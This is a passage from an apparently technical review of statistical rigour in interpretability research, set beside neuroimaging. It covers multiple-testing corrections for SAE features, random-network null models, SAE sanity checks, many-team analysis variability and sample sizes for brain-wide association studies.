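Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second conclusion does not follow, because the procedure limits false positives but not the number of real features it misses. With 4,096 sentences, a feature weakly linked to sentiment can easily fall short of the threshold.

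The test also measures whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. Suppose two features respond to praise and are nearly always active together. Neither adds much once the regression includes the other, so the procedure may select neither, even though both track sentiment.

The published counts give a rough upper limit on the number of useless features. Of the 512 features, 180 scored zero or below. A useless feature has at least a 50% chance of such a score, so no more than about 360 features, or 70%, should be useless. The counts don't give a lower limit, because weakly informative features also often score below zero.

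The 10% false discovery rate may not hold even for the 129 selected features. The guarantee requires knockoffs that behave like the originals, and Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and correlations. SAE features are zero on most text and never negative, while a Gaussian variable can be negative and is almost never exactly zero. For example, the feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of inputs, but its knockoff would have a different nonzero value for every sentence. Because the features and their knockoffs are not interchangeable, the scores of useless features need not be symmetric around zero, and the true false discovery rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

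A researcher could check this by shuffling the sentiment labels and repeating the whole procedure many times. With shuffled labels, every selected feature is a false positive, so a valid procedure at this level should select nothing in at least 90% of the runs.

The paper also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10%" of the 129 discoveries are false. But the false discovery rate is an average over repetitions, and the share of false discoveries in a single run can be higher. The rate also doesn't apply to a handful of features that a researcher later picks from the list. If 13 of the 129 are false, all ten features shown in a figure could be among those 13.

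Enkhbayar cites as further evidence the wide gap in scores between selected and rejected features, whose means differed by 1.79 standard deviations. But this comparison is circular, since taking the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations by the same formula.

### Corrections for heads, layers and models

Other researchers have corrected for multiple tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 18 experiments, covering three kinds of intervention on each of six models, and 14 remain significant at 5%. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which studies models trained on gene activity, applies the same procedure to 95 tests, and 63 remain significant.

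A correction covers only the tests the researcher includes in it. If a researcher screens 1,000 heads and then corrects only for the 18 experiments on the best ones, the correction does not account for the screening. This does no harm if the experiments use new prompts.

*ObserverBench* (2026) shows how testing on new prompts can largely replace a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers ranked 784 attention heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant part of the text. They ablated the top 32 one at a time and selected eight. They then used 256 separate prompts to compare those eight, as a group, with eight similar heads from the same layers. The selected heads affected the output much more. Because this final experiment makes only one comparison, the researchers do not have to correct it for the 784 heads they started with.

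Running more prompts is easy, so researchers may also be tempted to keep adding data until a result becomes significant, which raises the false positive rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting data. If a researcher scans many components and reports the best, it recommends dividing the permitted error rate among them, as in the Bonferroni correction, or using a version of false discovery rate control that also allows early stopping.

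Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain imaging papers corrected for multiple tests, but nobody seems to have done the same for interpretability papers. Enkhbayar says interpretability lacks principled methods for handling multiple tests, but gives no figures.

### When nearly every feature is significant

Correcting for thousands of tests is much more affordable for language model researchers than for imaging researchers. Suppose a feature's average activation differs by $\delta$ standard deviations between honest and deceptive prompts. With $n$ independent prompts of each kind, the test statistic is about

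$$z \approx \delta\sqrt{n/2}$$

A researcher needs about 390 prompts of each kind to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations 80% of the time at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features, the number rises to about 1,600. An imaging researcher making the same correction would have to scan about 1,200 more people per group.

But with enough prompts, trivial differences become significant too. A difference of 0.02 standard deviations would pass the Bonferroni threshold half the time with about 116,000 prompts of each kind. Honest and deceptive prompts usually differ a little in length, vocabulary and tone, and many features respond slightly to these differences. With enough data, nearly all the features could pass. The differences would be real, so these would not be false positives in the statistical sense, but the researcher would have learned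 little about deception.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) reports a similar problem with attention heads. The study examined how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records, and measured how much removing each of the model's 1,600 heads changed the model's preference for the token it chose. As a check, Saha Roy repeated the measurement in ordinary prose, where the model was not choosing a code, using a random letter as the target. There, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% found significant positive effects for 309 heads and negative effects for 282, together more than a third of all heads.

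The likely reason is that removing a head often changes the output slightly, whatever the model is doing. The null hypothesis of no effect is then false for many heads, so the correction cannot help. Saha Roy instead subtracted each head's average effect in ordinary prose from its effect where the model chose a code. When he tested one half of the prose positions against the other half in this way, no head was significant. The new measure still identified heads that mattered, since ablating the top eight removed 62% of the model's preference for the first letter of a code, while ablating eight random heads removed almost none.

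Researchers can also build a minimum effect into the null hypothesis by testing whether $\delta$ exceeds, say, 0.2 rather than whether it differs from zero. Adding prompts then makes the estimate more precise without making features with trivial effects significant. They could set the minimum by measuring how much features typically differ between two sets of honest prompts from different sources.

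A feature with a large and well-tested difference in activation may still have little effect on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used a statistical importance score with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction to select features for 11 tasks. One prompt asked what language people speak in Turkey, and Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked of the 39 selected features barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

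Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis to illustrate the point, but their overall results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. In cases where the ablation had an effect, predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in activation, were correct 91 to 97% of the time. Predictions from a probe fitted to the activations were correct only 17 to 35% of the time. Some of these failures probably arose because the probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt.

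## Untrained networks and other baselines

If a probe does better with real labels than with shuffled ones, the model's activations carry information about the property being probed. But that information may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. Language model researchers can check this by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, but brain imaging researchers have no untrained copy of a brain to use this way.

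### How an untrained network passes on information

Suppose a researcher replaces every weight in a model with a random number, then trains a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The model now turns each word into a random vector, but it uses the same vector every time the word appears. Let $c$ be the list of word counts in a review of $n$ words, and let the columns of $E$ be the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary. The average vector of the review is $h = Ec/n$, and a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

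$$w^\top h = \frac{1}{n}\,(E^\top w)^\top c$$

The probe gives each word a score, listed in $E^\top w$, and averages the scores over the review. If "awful" appears mostly in negative reviews, fitting the probe lowers the word's score. The probe can then beat chance on new reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Random layers on top of these vectors preserve much of the information. If a layer multiplies a vector $x$ by an invertible random matrix $R$, a probe can undo the multiplication, because the weights $(R^{-1})^\top w$ give the same result on $Rx$ as $w$ gives on $x$. Nonlinear functions distort the information, but each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, which still contains the original vector.

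### Saliency tests and control tasks

Researchers who study image classifiers compared trained and random networks before most language model researchers did. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's prediction. If a network computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient with respect to the input is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a map based on the gradient should change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, either all at once or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. Some maps still looked plausible with random weights.

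*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of this test depends on the images. The researchers put several objects in each image and trained separate models to classify different objects, so a correct map had to highlight a different object for each model. Two common methods, vanilla and guided backpropagation, both passed on these images, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

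Hewitt and Liang proposed a different baseline for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Critics questioned both parts of this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the best strategy is memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe predicted random part-of-speech labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had indicated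 the opposite. The random labels were probably easy to recover because each was attached to a word, and the activations identify the word. High accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, including to follow a model through training. During training, a model may become better at encoding which word it is reading, which would raise a probe's score on any task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) therefore subtracts the result on a control task from the result on the real task at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

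### Choosing a null model

Méloux and colleagues recommend testing interpretability results against explicit null models and stress that different null models are suited to different questions. The table covers five null models from their list and adds one that uses only the text.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score in the real model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained model's activations | The activations carry information about the property |
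| Random weights throughout | The text and the architecture | Training made the information easier to read |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about each token separately | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths and angles | The result depends on individual neurons |
| Early checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Later training added something |
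| Word counts or other surface features | The wording | The activations make more than the wording available |

An ordinary linear probe trained on randomly rotated activations performs as well as one trained on the originals, so a random rotation cannot test it. If $Q$ is the rotation, the weights $Qw$ give the same output on the rotated activations $Qh$ as $w$ gives on the original activations $h$. $Qw$ and $w$ have the same length, so the two probes perform equally well even if training penalizes the length of the weights. The rotation does test claims about individual neurons, because it replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them.

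To test a result, the researcher builds $B$ null models, runs the whole analysis on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the real model:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real model's score and $T_b$ is the score of null model $b$. Adding 1 counts the real model as one of the $B+1$ models. If the real model is no different from the null models, it is equally likely to have any rank, so it ranks first with probability $1/(B+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* gives the conditions under which the same formula is exact for randomly drawn permutations.

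The test is valid for any $B$, but $B$ limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 null models the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. A researcher who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null models. Comparing the real model's best layer with the best layer of each null model requires fewer null models.

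Méloux and colleagues write that fully randomising the weights leaves no "dead salmon" artefacts. This claim is slightly too strong, because a valid test with a threshold of 0.05 can still give significant results for up to 5% of random networks.

### Probes on BERT and Pythia

Their simplest example uses a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and tested whether the main patterns of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment. Some did at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. They do not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction for multiple tests, so this part resembles the salmon study. But a probe on the same random network beat chance in cross-validation, and such a correction would not necessarily remove that result.

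They then compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies.

| Property | Trained model and data | What they randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences | The whole model | Every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | The whole model | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
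| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M, a set of place names | All layers, but not the embeddings | The final layers were significantly better |

BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, though never enough to be significant. The test may also have been too weak to detect a real advantage. Each vector has 768 entries and each probe was trained on only 900 sentences, so a probe could easily overfit. Averaging over the words discards some of the information about word order, which the trained layers might use to recognise that "not good" is negative.

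The outer layers of BERT contain information about parts of speech. Most common words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe can learn a lot from the identity of the word, which random layers preserve. Comparing the trained model with random layers measures how much the trained model adds.

The experiment on places separates the contributions of the embeddings and the layers. A probe on the raw embeddings had an $R^2$ of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The model had therefore learned some geography, but much of the information the probe decoded was already in the embeddings of individual tokens. A researcher who compared only the final layer with guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

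In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the average of the random copies. This number is large partly because the random copies differed little from one another. If their $R^2$ values had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, 25 standard deviations would be a difference of 0.1.

Méloux and colleagues consider passing such tests a low bar. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, state exactly which claim it supports, and report its uncertainty. A null model can reveal a mismatch between claim and measurement, such as when researchers take a successful probe as proof that the network computed the property, but it cannot show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

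### SAEs trained on random transformers

Researchers often have a language model label an SAE's features, then measure how well each label predicts where its feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features have to come from a trained transformer to score well on this measure.

They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

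- the trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model with new random weights throughout, each weight matrix having the same mean and variance as in the trained model
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control that used the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time

In the control, even two occurrences of the same word have unrelated embeddings, so there should be nothing for a label to describe.

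For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had Llama-3.1-70B write the labels. They then marked tokens in various texts and asked the model to judge from the label whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the small models. This may help explain why label scores clearly separated trained from random transformers in an earlier Anthropic study, which used models with only one layer.

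The SAEs' reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. When Heap and colleagues shrank the SAE for Pythia-1B from 64 times the size of the residual stream to twice its size and allowed only four active features per token, reconstruction became clearly worse but the label scores hardly changed.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks yield interpretable features. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly inactive features, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same active features in new directions. Random layers may also make activations sparser. In a toy experiment, SAEs could describe the output of a random MLP more sparsely than they could describe dense Gaussian noise, even when the MLP's input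 was Gaussian noise. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

### Single words and more abstract features

Features can differ even when their average scores are similar. Many SAE features are active on only one token, and these are easy to label. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for instance, one sampled feature was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". A sampled feature from the trained model was active on the phrase "Economic Development" and related terms.

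To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy increased in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised models.

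Features in the noise control had high entropy because they were active on unrelated tokens, so entropy alone does not measure abstractness. Entropy is more informative when combined with how well a feature matches its label. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

The forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* includes a summary of how other interpretability researchers responded. They accepted the results but attributed them partly to the method of labelling and scoring features. This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' conclusion that average label scores are not enough to identify learned computation. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what is in random ones.

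### SAEs with frozen random parts

A random transformer tests whether a score depends on what the language model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead left the language model intact and prevented parts of the SAE from learning.

The first experiment used artificial data with known features. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK, a related design, recovered only three features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well using the wrong features.

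On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of partly random SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds. They froze the decoder at random directions in the first kind, froze the encoder at random weights in the second, and let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point in the third. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

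| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probe uses the feature that best separates examples of a concept from other texts. The editing score measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language it says people speak there. Automatic labels were 88% accurate for the nearly frozen SAE and 90% accurate for the fully trained one.

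Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they use a different baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder came closest to the fully trained SAEs on probing but did badly on editing, while the nearly frozen decoder matched them on editing but did worse on probing. In tests covering two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. If there were no real differences, we would expect one or two of every 30 comparisons to be significant by chance. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of a match, because three training runs are too few to detect small differences.

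The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point $u$, which allows it to become

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction perpendicular to $u$. If $v$ is the direction of a real feature, $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream of 2,304 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction would almost never start within 0.8 of a given feature, but this does not stop the SAE from learning a substantial part of it. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the largest possible similarity with a perpendicular feature is still 0.31. Probing accuracy then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

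The editing scores are also hard to interpret because they average success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance, and its probe was no better than guessing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar scores near 0.5 mainly indicate that neither SAE was much good at editing. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE scored 0.720, the frozen decoder was clearly worse.

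The probing results cast more doubt on using this metric to prove that features are meaningful. Among 73,728 features, some will separate texts about a concept from other texts by chance or because they respond to a few relevant words. The frozen SAEs also received activations from a trained language model, so their features could capture information that the model had learned. Their scores therefore show that an SAE can capture some of this information without finding the right directions, not that the model lacks it.

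### Checking the metrics directly

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. He repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores during SAE training, and, where possible, compared them with the SAEs' true quality on artificial data.

Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. The first starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers ablate the features most closely related to gender. On artificial data, an SAE with exactly the right features scored lower on this measure than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At some settings, scores on both measures fell as SAEs trained, so a researcher might conclude that training had made the SAE worse.

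Probes on small numbers of features were the most reliable measure. On one set of artificial tasks, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the SAE's true quality, depending on how many features the probe used. But they were still too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs. For the standard one-feature test, Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The 0.029 gap between the fully trained and frozen-decoder SAEs on Gemma-2-2B is smaller than this, although averaging over three runs makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

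These results weaken two common inferences: that an SAE with a high score has found the features a model uses, and that an SAE with a slightly higher score than another is better. The results do not show how many SAE features reflect learned computation, because a poor metric can give similar scores to good and bad features.

### What a match with a random network means

A feature can be real even if a random network has one just like it. The "papers" feature in the untrained Pythia does respond to the word "papers", so its label may be accurate. But it would be a mistake to present it as a concept the model learned in training. If a researcher only wants to detect a word in the input, it doesn't matter whether training produced the feature.

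Whether random networks match trained ones also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In language, a single rare word often indicates a concept, so random layers can pass on a useful signal. In chess, a concept can depend on the relative positions of several pieces. For example, a knight fork is a knight attacking two pieces at once, so no single input token identifies it.

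How researchers randomise a model also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues' re-randomised models, which kept the scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 models did. Training changes both the size of the weights and what they encode, so comparing a trained model with its step-0 version mixes the two effects.

### When the null model is too easy to beat

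A random network can be such a weak baseline that outperforming it shows little. Suppose a researcher tests whether words for animals have similar vectors. In a random model, "dog" and "cat" have unrelated vectors, so almost any trained model would do better. In the sentiment experiment, by contrast, random vectors were enough to predict sentiment because the same words appeared in the training and test reviews.

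Random sets of words can be just as weak a comparison. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) took 50 words for each concept, such as animals or professions, and looked for residual stream entries that tended to have the same sign for all of them. Every concept they tested did better than a baseline of 100 random sets of 50 words in all four language models. Random words have little in common, so the result shows that related words have similar signs, but not which part of the model makes them similar. To find out whether the layers contribute, a researcher would have to keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers. The paper's other results suggest that the embeddings account for much of this similarity, since at least 163 of the concepts were found in the embeddings alone in every trained model.

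*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) tests whether BERT's activations distinguish words related to time, space, causality and character in fiction, using a null model that is even easier to beat. Its control probe received random vectors with the same variance as the real ones but no linguistic information. Beating this control shows that BERT's vectors carry some information about the categories, but a simple list of words might beat it too.

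Baselines that use the text give a more demanding comparison. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one control on short character sequences from the text, without using the language model, and another on random projections of the activations to 64 numbers. A random projection keeps part of the original information, so a good score on it shows only that the information survives compression and doesn't count against the main probe.

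*Learning to Read Out* (2026) matched the null model to the data more closely. It tested, at 32 points in training, whether the vectors that Pythia-160M uses to predict tokens contain categories of meaning. As a control, it replaced the words in each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and type, whose vectors also had similar lengths. A probe that had only learned to recognise common or capitalised words would do equally well on these random tokens. The paper used only 20 random sets per category, so a category was significant at 0.05 only if it beat all 20.

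*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a null model built around one suspected shortcut. The probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would let it solve a task when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the success labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the relationship between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

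## Small samples and many defensible analyses

A result that beats a suitable null model may still fail to replicate because the next study uses different people or prompts, or because its researchers analyse the data differently. A larger sample reduces the effect of the choice of people or prompts, but not the effect of the choice of analysis.

### Sampling error and analytic variation

Suppose an effect has a true strength of $\theta$, and a study estimates it as

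$$\hat\theta = \theta + s + a$$

Here $s$ is the error from the particular sample and $a$ is the deviation that comes from the choice of analysis. Let $s$ have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ people, and let $a$ vary between reasonable analyses with a variance of $\tau^2$. If the analyses deviate independently and without a common bias, the average of $K$ analyses of the same data has a variance of

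$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{K}$$

For a weak correlation, $\sigma$ is about 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, one analysis of 25 people has a standard error of about 0.22. Seventy analyses of the same 25 people reduce it only to 0.20. With 2,500 people, the standard error is 0.10 for one analysis and about 0.02 for seventy.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risky gains and losses. All but one of the teams had previously published fMRI research. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine predefined hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its usual methods and answering yes or no to each. No two teams chose the same pipeline (the full sequence of processing and analysis steps).

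Only one hypothesis had the support of most teams (84.3%). For each of three others, 5.7% of teams reported a significant result, and for each of the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (the maximum possible is 50%).

The teams' statistical maps agreed more than their conclusions did. For each hypothesis, most teams' maps fell into one large cluster, and the average correlation between maps in that cluster ranged from 0.44 to 0.85 across hypotheses. After the teams applied their significance thresholds, the active voxels barely overlapped, and their number ranged from zero to tens of thousands. A threshold can turn a small difference into opposite answers, since statistics of 3.0 and 3.2 fall on different sides of a cut-off of 3.1. Different thresholds do not fully explain the disagreement, however, because the conclusions varied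 about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps.

Some of the variation came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that correlated negatively with those of the main cluster. Four of these teams had used models that did not properly separate the response to the size of a gain from the general response to the task. Among the legitimate choices, smoothness had the clearest influence, with teams whose maps were smoother reporting significant results more often.

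Researchers also expected far more positive results than the teams found. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran prediction markets in which people traded on the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The average prediction was 60% among team members and 69% among other researchers, but the actual average was about 28%. Team members' predictions still put the hypotheses in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They had seen their own team's results and tended to bet in line with them.

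Agreement was somewhat better in a similar project on functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood oxygen with light shone through the scalp. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports 38 analyses, and at least 80% of groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses. In the fMRI study, at least 80% agreed on four of nine.

### How many people a brain-wide association needs

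All 70 teams analyzed the same 108 people, so sampling error did not contribute to their disagreement. Sampling error is the main problem in brain-wide association studies, which relate differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) measured it using three datasets with about 50,000 people in total, whereas the median brain imaging study has about 25 people.

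In 3,928 children with little head motion, the median strength of a correlation between a brain measure and a trait was 0.01. Only the top 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. In a study of 25 people, the 99% confidence interval extends 0.52 in each direction, so two such studies can easily produce strong correlations of opposite sign.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a weak correlation $r$ at a threshold of 0.05, a study needs roughly

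$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{r}\right)^2$$

people, which is about 2,200 for $r = 0.06$. With a Bonferroni correction for all the connections tested, Marek and colleagues put the number at 9,500. They also measured how often an association was significant in two separate samples of the same size. At a threshold of 0.05, the rate was about 5% for samples of fewer than 500 people and 25% for samples of 1,964. Stricter thresholds lowered it further, because in a small sample only correlations that chance has inflated can pass them.

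These numbers do not apply to all fMRI research. Marek and colleagues note that 25 people are enough to map the average organisation of brain networks, and that studies of changes within a person, such as the response to a task or a treatment, usually find larger effects. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) used 77,695 scans from 63 datasets to estimate how much the design matters. The standardised effect of age on grey matter volume averaged 0.39 in studies that scanned people repeatedly and 0.08 in those that scanned them once. Recruiting more people from both ends of the age range reduced the sample needed for 80% replicability from about 200 people to fewer than 100. But brain volume is related much more strongly to age than to most psychological traits, and repeated scans do not help with a trait that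 stays constant, such as sex in these datasets.

Other critics argued that researchers need fewer people if they combine many connections into one prediction. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, predicted six characteristics of young adults from their functional connectivity. For five of the six, 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable results.

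In *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on 64 combinations of brain measure and trait in a larger and more diverse sample of children. With 1,000 people to train on, 31% of the predictions replicated, compared with 14% with 500 people and none with 75. They also noted that one of the six characteristics was age and that the other five were related cognitive measures.

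The two results are compatible. The young adults each spent an hour in the same scanner, whereas the children were each scanned for 20 minutes, across 21 sites. A few hundred people can be enough to predict general cognitive ability, and even among the children, 400 were enough. Most mental health traits are harder to predict and need thousands of people.

### How circuits change with prompts and settings

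Language model researchers can easily add prompts, which might make their results more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested this for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the one about Mary and John, matching a verb to its subject, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt.

Their circuits consist of edges, which are connections between components. To score an edge, a researcher replaces the value it carries with the value from an altered prompt and measures how much the output changes. The researcher then averages each edge's scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Exact scores take a long time to compute, so most researchers estimate them from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching.

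In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was typically about half the mean. For the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean, so strong edges stay in the circuit. But small errors can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of it.

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

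$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed between runs | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement from one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same broader distribution | 0.790 | 0.300 |
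| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts about verbs. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

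The method's settings mattered even more. On the task about years, the team tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six had a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20, so there was almost no reason to prefer one over another for its accuracy. The six circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, and the smallest shared only three edges with the largest.

The results for Mary and John in the same model are less informative. The circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so differences between them reveal little about whether good circuits are stable.

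Méloux and colleagues cite earlier evidence, including Zhang and Nanda (2024), that the way researchers alter the prompt affects the result. They also added random noise of different strengths to GPT-2 Small's token embeddings, and the circuit they found changed with the strength of the noise. This is not necessarily an error, since a component may matter for large disturbances but not for small ones. A researcher who tests only one strength cannot tell whether the circuit depends on it.

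### SAEs trained from different random seeds

An SAE's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another and counted the pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

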